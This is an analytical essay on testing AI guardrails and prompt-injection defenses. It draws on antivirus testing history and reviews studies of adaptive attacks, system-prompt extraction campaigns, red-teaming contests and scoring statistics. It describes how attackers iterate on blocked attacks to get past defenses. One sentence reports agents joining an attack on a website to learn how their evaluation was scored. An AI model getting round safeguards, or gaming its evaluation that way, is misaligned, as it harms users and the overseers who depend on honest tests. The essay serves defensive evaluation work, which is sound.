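Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with an accuracy of 91.0 percent, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8 percent. This drop of 57.2 points was the largest in the study. Eight other guardrails dropped by between 6.5 and 45.6 points. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error on the second score is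 about 8 points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

Part of the difference in accuracy between the two sets comes from their shares of harmless prompts, not from the novelty of the attacks. Accuracy counts both the harmless prompts that a guardrail lets through and the harmful ones that it stops. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A lenient guardrail will therefore have a lower accuracy on the new set even if it detects attacks equally well in both.

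The mix of prompts explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, from 51.1 to 24.8 percent. Over the whole test, it let through 97.3 percent of harmless prompts and stopped 21.8 percent of harmful ones. If those rates had been the same in both sets, its accuracy would have been about 51 percent on the public prompts and 27 percent on the new ones. But the mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because Young's totals imply that it stopped about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 29 and 36 percent of the harmful new ones.

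Tuning is one possible reason, but the new prompts were also different. Many of the public prompts are blunt requests for something harmful, such as a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the new ones put the request in a plausible professional setting. In one, the sender claims to work for a company's supplier and asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate on the prompts in business language was 96.8 percent. Guardrails that had done poorly on the public prompts also failed on these, which suggests that the prompts were simply hard.

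Some of the new prompts may not have been attacks. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information). A guardrail that lets this question through has not obviously made a mistake. The labelers almost always agreed with one another, but outsiders cannot check the labels because Young withheld the detailed templates to prevent misuse.

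Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove that any guardrail trained on the public prompts. Its recommendation to judge guardrails mainly by how little their scores drop is harder to accept. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent, but random guessing would average 50 percent on both sets, with no drop. A buyer should look at the score on unseen attacks, together with the false positive rate.

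### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger contrast in *GuardNet*. They use F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and ranges from 0 for a detector that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect one. Protectai-v2, a prompt injection detector, scored 1.000 on one set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on another set of 200. Neves and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that the detector had memorized its training data.

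But protectai-v2's perfect score was on the private set. The developers of GuardNet had a language model write those 50 prompts, so protectai-v2 cannot have memorized them word for word. At most, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge, the language model may have reproduced attack patterns that were already public. The score of zero was on JBB-Behaviors, a public set. If protectai-v2 had been tuned to that set, it should have done well on it.

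A simpler explanation is that the two sets test for different things. JBB-Behaviors contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmful requests are plain ones like the cryptocurrency example, with no jailbreak or injected instructions. The harmless requests contain no injections either, so a detector that looks only for injections should flag nothing in the set. Protectai-v2 came close, flagging none of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

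The zero also depends on where the developers set the alarm threshold, the score above which a detector flags a prompt. Neves and colleagues present each F1 on this set as the best a detector achieved at any threshold. That cannot be true of the zero, because any detector would flag all 200 requests at a low enough threshold and get an F1 of 0.67. GuardNet's own F1 on the set, 0.714, is only slightly better than flagging everything.

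GuardNet's development is clearer evidence of tuning, although nobody trained it on the test prompts. Its F1 on the 50 private prompts rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when its developers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. They had tried many thresholds on those same prompts and reported the best result. Neves and colleagues themselves warn that choosing a threshold on the final test set makes results look too good.

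### Separating tuning from difficulty

A control can show how much of a drop in detection rate comes from harder attacks. For example, a guardrail's rate might fall from 91 percent on public attacks to 34 percent on new ones, a drop of 57 points. The tester runs the same attacks against a second guardrail that never saw the public set, and its rate falls from 80 to 60 percent. That 20-point drop cannot come from tuning, so it is an estimate of how much harder the new attacks are. If the control is comparable, tuning would explain the other 37 points.

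The control should look for the same kinds of attack as the guardrail being tested and be about as strict. Protectai-v2 would be a poor control for a guardrail that screens harmful requests. Even with a good control, 37 points is a rough estimate, because it rests on assuming that harder attacks lower both guardrails' detection rates by the same number of points. The tester could instead assume that harder attacks reduce both guardrails' odds of detection by the same factor. The control's odds fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1. Reducing the first guardrail's odds by the same factor would lower its detection rate from 91 to 79 percent and leave 45 points unexplained.

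Testers can use several kinds of control. A guardrail released before the public set came out cannot have been trained on it, though it may be weaker in other ways. Researchers who train their own detectors can leave one collection of prompts out of the training data and test on it. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fomin that compared this method with the usual one, in which training and test prompts come from the same collections. The usual method inflated a common measure of detection by up to 8.4 points. That measure is not accuracy, so the figure is little help in estimating how much of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop came from tuning.

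The maintainer of a new test suite can avoid most of this difficulty by preparing 1,000 attacks in the same way, publishing 500 chosen at random, and keeping the rest private. The two halves are then equally hard, apart from chance differences. If a guardrail later stops 90 percent of the published attacks and 75 percent of the private ones, exposure to the published half is the likely cause, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. If the guardrail improves equally on both halves, the improvement extends beyond the published attacks. Different wordings of one attack must go into the same half, because a vendor that trains on one wording may also improve on the others.

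### Keeping attacks private

Held-out sets have often leaked in antivirus testing. Corrons and Zwienenberg report that vendors have asked to buy testers' collections before a test. Some testers gave paying vendors a large collection in advance and then drew the test samples from it. Cloud lookups leak samples even when the tester is honest. If vendor A's product uses an engine licensed from vendor Z, and the tester tests A's product first, Z's servers may receive the samples that the product missed. Z can then add detections for them before the tester gets to Z's product. AMTSO suggests that testers monitor the traffic between products and vendors' servers, and decrypt it if necessary.

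A tester can't avoid revealing a private attack set to the vendor of a hosted AI model, because the vendor receives every prompt. The set is unseen only until the tester first uses it on that vendor's model. A downloadable model or guardrail can run on a computer with no internet connection, so the tester can safely reuse the set.

A contract can forbid the vendor to store the prompts or train on them, but the tester still needs a way to detect a breach. The tester can use half of a private prompt set in the first test and run both halves a few months later. If the model has improved much more on the half used in the first test, the vendor has probably used those prompts. Testers may be reluctant to confront a vendor, however. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organization METR, told Axios that testers depend on access that companies grant voluntarily and so have to stay on good terms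 with them.

Vendors can also tune to a private set without seeing any of it. If a vendor gets a new score after every change to its product, it can keep the changes that raise the score, much as GuardNet's developers did with their threshold. To limit this, the tester can restrict the number of attempts, round the scores, and use fresh attacks for the final result. But a vendor that sees only a rounded score cannot tell which attacks succeeded, so it is less able to fix real weaknesses or spot the tester's errors.

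Keeping the attacks secret also makes bad test cases harder to find. Nobody outside the testing organization can check whether an "attack" is actually an innocent question about security, and readers have to trust the organization not to favor a vendor or sell early access. An outside auditor could inspect a random sample of the attacks under a confidentiality agreement, though readers would then have to trust the auditor.

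Testers can reduce this problem by keeping the attacks private during a test, publishing them afterward, and preparing new ones for the next round. Outsiders can then check the labels and vendors can learn from their failures, although a ranking may stand for months before anyone finds an error in it. The main drawback is that testers constantly need new attacks. Rewording a jailbreak is cheap, but some tests need software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

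A tester can mark published files to make later copying easier to detect. The marker is usually a long random string of characters, which developers can also use to filter the files out of their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. If it cannot, the tester learns little, because people often copy test prompts without the marker. Even when a model completes the string, that does not show that the training raised its score.

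Kaspersky's harmless files were another kind of marker, since a product that flagged them had probably copied the verdict. An AI test suite could include a few harmless, oddly worded requests that its public list labels as attacks. A guardrail that blocks these but allows similar requests has probably learned the list. False labels can do damage, though. ESET noted that after Kaspersky's experiment at least two products flagged a trivial program built with the same software tools, possibly as a result. The maintainer should therefore use few decoys, make them unlike anything users would normally write, and leave them out of the score.

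Testers may also have to protect a held-out set from the model under test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry with METR, Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI agents who joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face most often did so to learn how their evaluation was scored.

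## Testing against attackers who adapt

A held-out set contains attacks the vendor has not seen, but the people who wrote them usually had not seen the product. A real attacker can study how the product responded to a failed attack, change the attack and try again, so even a held-out set can overstate how well a product will protect its users. Antivirus testers dealt with part of this problem from about 2008, when they began to run malware against the whole product instead of only scanning stored files.

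### Running malware instead of scanning it

In most large tests, automated systems copied files from a network drive to the test machine, where the products scanned them. eWeek remarked in 2008 that users don't run their computers that way. Scanning also didn't test the layers of a product that watch running programs. AMTSO's *Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization Publishes Testing Guidelines* (2008) attributes the organization's founding to a growing mismatch between how products protected users and how tests measured that protection.

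AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), which AMTSO first adopted in October 2008, describes the alternative. The tester installs one product on a clean machine and introduces one piece of malware by the route it would take to a real user, such as a download from a website. After giving the product time to respond, the tester checks which files and settings have changed, then restores the machine and repeats the process with the next sample. This can reveal damage that a scan would miss, such as when a product removes malware only after the malware has sent the user's passwords to a criminal.

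AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016, dating from May 2010) recommend leaving all of a product's layers on and judging it by whether the user was protected. Some testers had been disabling parts of a product to isolate a single layer, according to eWeek's *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*. AMTSO's June 2026 draft on agentic security products applies the same principle to AI, giving a product credit for prevention if it blocks a fraudulent payment, even if it let the malicious instruction reach the model.

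The added realism makes tests smaller and harder to repeat. Running samples one at a time is slow, so dynamic tests usually include fewer of them. Results also change from day to day, because vendors update their products and the servers that malware depends on disappear. A malicious website may not serve the same file twice, so two products may not face the same attack. When a product asks whether to block a program, it passes or fails depending on which button the tester clicks.

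AMTSO warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single run. It suggests keeping detailed logs and repeating the test with new samples, such as every day for a month. Testers can also record an attack and replay it to every product, which makes the test repeatable. Live attacks usually can't be repeated, but good logs let others verify what happened.

A dynamic test is still not adaptive, because the malware's author finished it before the test began and does not react when a product blocks it. But AI researchers routinely keep altering a blocked attack until it gets through, and their results show how much difference further attempts can make.

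### Twelve defenses attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and others rely on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose automated attack that took no account of the defense.

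Nasr and colleagues used four families of adaptive attack. Three were automated and repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. The first used the target model's internal calculations to guide its revisions, the second trained an attacking model by rewarding success, and the third searched by varying its most promising attempts. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

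Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. The clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel tasks. Two defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep the model focused on the user's request. Success rates against them were as low as 1 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95 percent with the adaptive search. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, still let 71 percent of attacks through.

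These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmark and the attack varied from one to another. The conditions also favored the attackers. They had ample computing power, and when they attacked filters, their search could use the filter's confidence score, which many products would not reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A buyer needs to know both, since a filter that stops careless attackers may be worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for this, as one part of a wider defense.

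On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a human success if any one of several hundred people succeeded. Even so, a tester relying on the search alone would have declared nearly a third of those cases secure when they were not.

### How large the gap is

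*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on two small downloadable models. For each defense, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. The gap was 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and averaged 15.8 points across the two models.

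But the rates are not directly comparable, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 test cases and the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which He and colleagues had chosen because the model was vulnerable in them. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have required too many resources. Suppose a model is vulnerable in 168 of the 420 cases, and a fixed attack succeeds in only 84 of those. Its success rate is 20 percent on the full set but 50 percent on the vulnerable cases. Comparing the two rates would show a 30-point gap even though the attack was the same. He and colleagues could have avoided this problem by also reporting the fixed attacks' results on the same 40 cases. Given what Nasr and colleagues found, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

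The two studies' results also differ for particular defenses. On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign 96 percent of the time, whereas no adaptive attack by He and colleagues succeeded against it more than 50 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B. The underlying models differed, and the attackers' effort may have too. An adaptive success rate is specific to one attacker and one defense, so it means little without a description of both.

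He and colleagues also introduce their own defense, RETA, which trains an agent to check that each action follows from the user's request. Across the six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 2.92 percent on one model and 3.75 percent on the other. If every attack ran on 40 cases, that is 7 and 9 successes out of 240. He and colleagues also checked whether the agent still completed the user's task, since an agent could avoid every injection by giving up. The result is promising, but developers had also initially reported near-zero rates for most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Outsiders, including human attackers, now need to test RETA.

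### What persistence adds

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons et al., 2026) measured how long defenses last. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defenses. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, into a chatbot's system prompt and had a second AI system try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and used the chatbot's responses to plan the next round. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

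The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 for each secret and small amounts for other text from the system prompt. After 25 rounds, only the chatbot with no defense had leaked everything. They then continued the attacks until a leak scored at least 0.9 or the attacker had used 500 rounds.

| Defense | Round of first leak scoring 0.9 or more | Attempts by then |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 | 390 |
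| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 | 2,770 |
| Filtering the output | None in 500 rounds | 5,000 |

Repeating the campaigns might change the order, but a 25-round test would have been too short. Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a tester could not have used the early results to predict a break.

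The output filter had no recorded leaks, either alone or combined with the other defenses, in three runs of 500 rounds each. (Deep and colleagues give the total as 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.) The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing a piece of the system prompt, so an attacker cannot use persuasion to get past it. But the scoring program also looked for exact text. If the model had revealed a secret in an altered form, the filter could have let the answer through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The result therefore shows only that the filter blocks exact copies. The protected text must also be specified in advance, so this kind of filter is little help against an agent that sends a harmful email.

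Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense that depended on the model eventually broke, but one of their own results complicates this. When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored only 0.1, too low to include even one secret. A combination of weak defenses may therefore hold up longer than any one of them, at least against this attacker.

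They also tested three models with their default safety settings and no added defense. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to do so. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it defends better or because it attacks less well. To compare vendors' models, a tester needs to use the same attacker against all of them.

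### Public contests

Contests let many people attack the same models under the same rules. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran one with $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025).

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with a $40,000 prize fund, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly across models, even the 0.5 percent rate would mean about 100 successful attacks.

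The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit only their best efforts for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to an attacker who gets a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually know less. However, the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so one of those experts could succeed more often than the average rate.

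The overall success rate was 3.4 percent in the 2025 contest and 3.2 percent in the later one. The models, tasks, prizes and rules all changed between the two, so the similar rates don't show that security stayed the same. Organizers could make successive contests easier to compare by including the same downloadable model each time. If attacks on that model succeed twice as often as before, the attackers have improved or the tasks have become easier, and readers can account for that when judging the newer models.

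Hiding the models' names, as both contests did, keeps participants from choosing targets by reputation. But it does not equalize effort across models, since participants can still switch to whichever model seems easiest. An organizer who wants a ranking could assign participants to models at random and give each one the same number of attempts.

Contests also supply attacks for fixed test lists. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that attacks developed against resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A list of attacks that succeeded against weak models would therefore make the most resistant models look almost invulnerable.

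### Results for current models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card uses a list of attacks from contests. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and ran them on newer ones. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 1.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2 percent for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Because the list is fixed, these figures measure repeated attempts by an attacker who doesn't adapt. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had targeted, because such models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but the reason for doing so implies that people who tailored attacks to Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

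OpenAI instead trained an AI system, GPT-Red, to find attacks. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, while indirect injections in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gains on a vendor's own test are evidence of progress, but nobody can use these figures to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because the attackers were different.

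Testing with fixed jailbreaks now reveals little about some leading models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Jailbreaks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each response, so a test using only fixed attacks would have missed most of the remaining weaknesses.

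### Specifying the attacker

Standard writers must choose between comparability and realism. A static test treats every product alike and is easy to repeat, but vendors can learn its contents. An adaptive test is more like a real attack, but its result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. A standard can reduce that dependence by defining the attacker as carefully as the product, but AMTSO's June draft sets no limit on an attacker's attempts or computing power.

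The specification should first define what the attacker can see. A person using a chatbot sees only its answers, but someone who has downloaded a guardrail can inspect all of it. The specification should also state what the attacker knows about the defense. Nasr and colleagues broke a defense called MELON 76 percent of the time when their attacking system had no information about how it worked, and 95 percent of the time when it had full details. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know the design, because designs leak and attackers can often work them out.

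The tester must limit attempts and computing power. One well-known automated attack queries its target 256,000 times to produce a single attack string, and a tester who counted only the final string would report one attempt. For automated attacks, the tester should report the attacking model and its version. For human attackers, the tester should report their number, experience, hours and pay.

A specification for a hosted agent might look like this, with figures that a tester would adjust to the product:

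| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary accounts; the attacker sees the agent's answers but no confidence scores |
| Knowledge | A full description of the defense, except passwords and keys |
| Automated attacker | One named model and published attack software, the same for every product |
| Human attackers | Ten experienced people, 20 hours each per product, assigned in random order |
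| Attempts | Up to 1,000 per test case, counting every query |
| Computing power | At most $50 per test case at list prices |
| Stopping rule | The first confirmed success, or either limit |
| Main result | Share of test cases broken within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts |

Testers have to set the stopping rule before the test starts. Otherwise they could give up early on a product that seems secure and keep going on one that seems weak. If the attacker never succeeds, the report should state the result with the attack budget, such as "no success in 1,000 attempts", rather than call the product secure.

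Testers should plot the main result as a curve of attack success against the number of attempts, because the ranking of products can change as attempts increase. Suppose attacks on product A succeed in 2 percent of test cases on the first attempt and 60 percent within 1,000 attempts, while the figures for product B are 5 percent and 20 percent. Product A is safer against a casual attacker, but product B is safer against a determined one. Success rates can also rise steeply in real tests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a very strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100.

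Repeated attempts can also change how the product behaves during the test. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it considers risky, so 1,000 attempts from one account may be treated more strictly than 1,000 spread over 50 accounts. AMTSO similarly warned in 2010 that testing a cloud-based antivirus product with rare malware might trigger a security response from the vendor. Testers should therefore state how many accounts they used and whether the vendor blocked any.

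Adaptive attacks also require a more reliable judge. An automated attacker searches for high scores, so if the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the attacker will tend to produce more answers of that kind. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for this reason.

### When a static test is enough

A static test is enough to show that a product is bad. If old, public attacks succeed against a model, an attacker doesn't need to adapt, and the tester can skip finding out what a more determined attacker could do. A static test can also show whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

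Fresh fixed attacks can also approximate the threat from a criminal who sends one malicious email to thousands of people and never learns which agents followed its instructions. The approximation fails if the criminal can buy the same agent and practice on it first, as anyone can with a public product.

A vendor that claims its product resists determined attackers needs results from adaptive tests to support the claim. A certifier could run the static test on every version and the adaptive test once or twice a year, or after a major change to the model or its guardrails. Products that fail the static test need not take the more expensive adaptive test.

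## Scoring results and reporting uncertainty

Reviewers can agree on every recorded outcome of a test and still name different winners. Harley cites a case in which magazines in two countries used the same test, and one product came first in one magazine and last in the other. He points out that the importance a reviewer gives to false positives can change a ranking dramatically. Take three imaginary products, each tested on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless files:

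| Product | Attacks stopped | Harmless files blocked | First percentage minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 6% | 93 |
| B | 97% | 1% | 96 |
| C | 94% | 0% | 94 |

A reviewer who looks only at detection ranks product A first. One who subtracts false positives from detections ranks B first and A last. A company that cannot tolerate any false positives will choose C, which the first reviewer ranked last. All three calculated correctly, but they disagree about how many wrongly blocked files offset one stopped attack, so a tester who publishes a combined score should state the ratio it uses.

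### The VB100 pass mark

Virus Bulletin's VB100 award originally avoided this trade-off by allowing no missed WildList samples and no false alarms. Products had to detect each sample both in a scan of stored files and when a program opened it. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed a 2008 test on Windows Vista. McAfee's business product lost the award over one sample of the Virut virus, although Virus Bulletin's reviewer called the product's detection rates "dependably excellent".

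Under such a rule, even a large vendor can fail through bad luck. If a product has a 99.9 percent chance of detecting each sample independently, it will detect all 678 entries on the April 2008 WildList only about half the time (0.999^678 ≈ 0.51). A vendor could also lose the award through a clerical error. In 2007 CA's home product missed about 20 listed samples that its business product detected. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 update* (2007) attributes the misses to old detection data, which CA submitted partly because an office move coincided with the deadline.

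Virus Bulletin dropped its all-or-nothing rule in version 1.1 of its methodology. A product could now pass even if it missed up to 0.5 percent of the malware and flagged up to 0.01 percent of the clean files. Virus Bulletin expected these limits to allow 12 to 16 misses and 9 or 10 false positives. It also began to count each missed sample only once, even if the product missed it in two parts of the test or on two versions of Windows.

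Version 1.4 introduced grades, from A+ for detecting at least 99.5 percent of the malware down to D for at least 75 percent. Virus Bulletin failed a product that detected less than 75 percent or flagged more than 0.05 percent of the clean files (50 in 100,000). A vendor no longer lost its certification after one failure, only after two in a row. The 75 percent minimum still applied in the last test of 2025, according to the vendor Emsisoft.

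The fall from 100 to 75 percent exaggerates how much easier the test became. Vendors could get the WildList samples in advance, whereas the newer test uses recent malware that Virus Bulletin mostly collects itself. The grades are also still partly arbitrary, as the old rule was. In a set of 1,500 samples, a product that misses seven earns an A+, while one that misses eight earns an A.

### Weighting attacks

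The VB100 counts every sample equally, although some malware reaches far more people than other malware. If product A misses one virus that reaches 10,000 users in a month, and product B misses 20 viruses that each reach 50 users, B has 20 times as many misses but exposes at most 1,000 people, compared with 10,000 for A. A tester can account for this difference by weighting each sample by the number of users who encounter it and reporting the weighted share that a product stops. For someone choosing a product for a home computer, that share is closer to the actual risk than a plain count.

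The main objection to a weighted score is that it hides rare attacks. If one virus accounts for 90 percent of all encounters, a product that stops only that virus scores 90 percent. Spyware written for a single company has almost no weight, though for that company it may be the most important sample in the test. A bank or a government office should therefore look at the unweighted results as well.

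The weights can also be wrong. Harley warns against assuming that a vendor's detection statistics are a sound basis for estimating how common malware is. Those statistics count only what the vendor's product recognized, so malware that the product missed looks rare and gets too little weight. A tester could reduce this bias by combining data from several vendors and leaving out a vendor's own data when scoring its product.

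AI testers mostly lack data on how often attackers use each jailbreak, so they cannot weight techniques by prevalence. Goel and colleagues counted every technique equally in their 2025 jailbreak test for MLCommons and noted that the less effective techniques dampened the impact of the few strong ones on the score. For example, if two techniques succeed 60 percent of the time and eight succeed 5 percent of the time, the average is 16 percent. Adding ten more techniques that succeed 5 percent of the time lowers the average to 10.5 percent, even though the model is no safer.

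Testers could also weight results by severity. The June 2026 draft of AMTSO's guidance on agentic security products lets testers count all scenarios equally for now and leaves weights for severity and harm to users to later versions. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to rate jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope, and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Such ratings would keep an average from hiding a rare jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon. But severity is a judgment, so testers should publish the unweighted results too.

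### When a difference is too small to rank

A product that detects nine samples out of ten looks 10 points worse than one that detects all ten, and Harley mentions this as a way in which reviews magnify small differences. A confidence interval shows how little the result proves. It is the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For small samples or rates near 0 or 100 percent, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

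(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of samples, *p* the share that the product detected, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.6–100% |

A 10-point difference in scores doesn't justify a ranking when the test uses ten samples, because the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. With 1,000 samples, the same difference is far too large to be due to chance.

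One product can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. A tester who ran both on the same samples can make a more sensitive comparison by looking only at the samples on which they disagree. The test of ten has one such sample, and if the products were equally good, it would be equally likely to favor either. To meet the usual 5 percent standard, one product would have to win at least six disagreements, even if it lost none.

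A count of zero also needs an interval. No false alarms on 100 clean files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, which is high enough to make most products unbearable to use. Virus Bulletin gives this as a reason for scanning files without running them, which lets it test 100,000 clean files and reliably distinguish a rate of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent.

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Ten wordings of the same jailbreak are closer to one test case than to ten, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. The calculations also leave out errors in judging whether an attack succeeded.

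### One attempt and a hundred

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still pose a high risk if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 percent chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt. The formula predicts 99 percent success within 100 attempts, but The Decoder reported 63 percent. This is probably because the attack worked easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, where repeating it achieved little. In the extreme case, an attack always succeeds in 1 percent of scenarios and never in the rest, so the success rate stays at 1 percent however often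 the attacker tries.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. They may become less likely to succeed if the vendor blocks suspicious accounts. Testers therefore have to measure success over many attempts and cannot calculate it from the success rate of a single attempt.

Published rates often cover only one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons breaks a model in one attempt. In November 2026 it was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, about four times as high. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 99.7 percent chance against Neon. The real figures are probably lower, but a large relative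 difference on the first attempt may still matter little against a persistent attacker.

Testers can also report how much an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each model it tested. The estimate was below $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost estimate includes failed attempts, and a buyer can compare it with what an attacker might gain, but it goes out of date as prices fall and people publish better attacks.

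### Why most alarms can be false

Whether a filter's alarms are usually right depends on how common attacks are, even if it detects 99 percent of attacks and flags only 1 percent of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. The filter catches 99 of the attacks and flags 9,999 of the harmless requests, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, are correct.

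In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, 99 percent of the same filter's alarms would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though a customer's security staff would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. If the filter caught every attack, the customer's share of correct alarms would still be about 1 percent, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to about 50 percent. Most files on a computer are also harmless, which is a good reason for the VB100 to tolerate far more misses than false alarms.

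False alarms also accumulate when an agent works through a long task. If a guardrail checks each of 50 actions and has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly blocking each one, it will interrupt about 39 percent of legitimate tasks. Vendors of guardrails for agents should therefore report false alarms per task as well as per check. False alarms matter less if they only send the request to a slower, more accurate filter, because the user may never notice.

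### The MLCommons resilience gap

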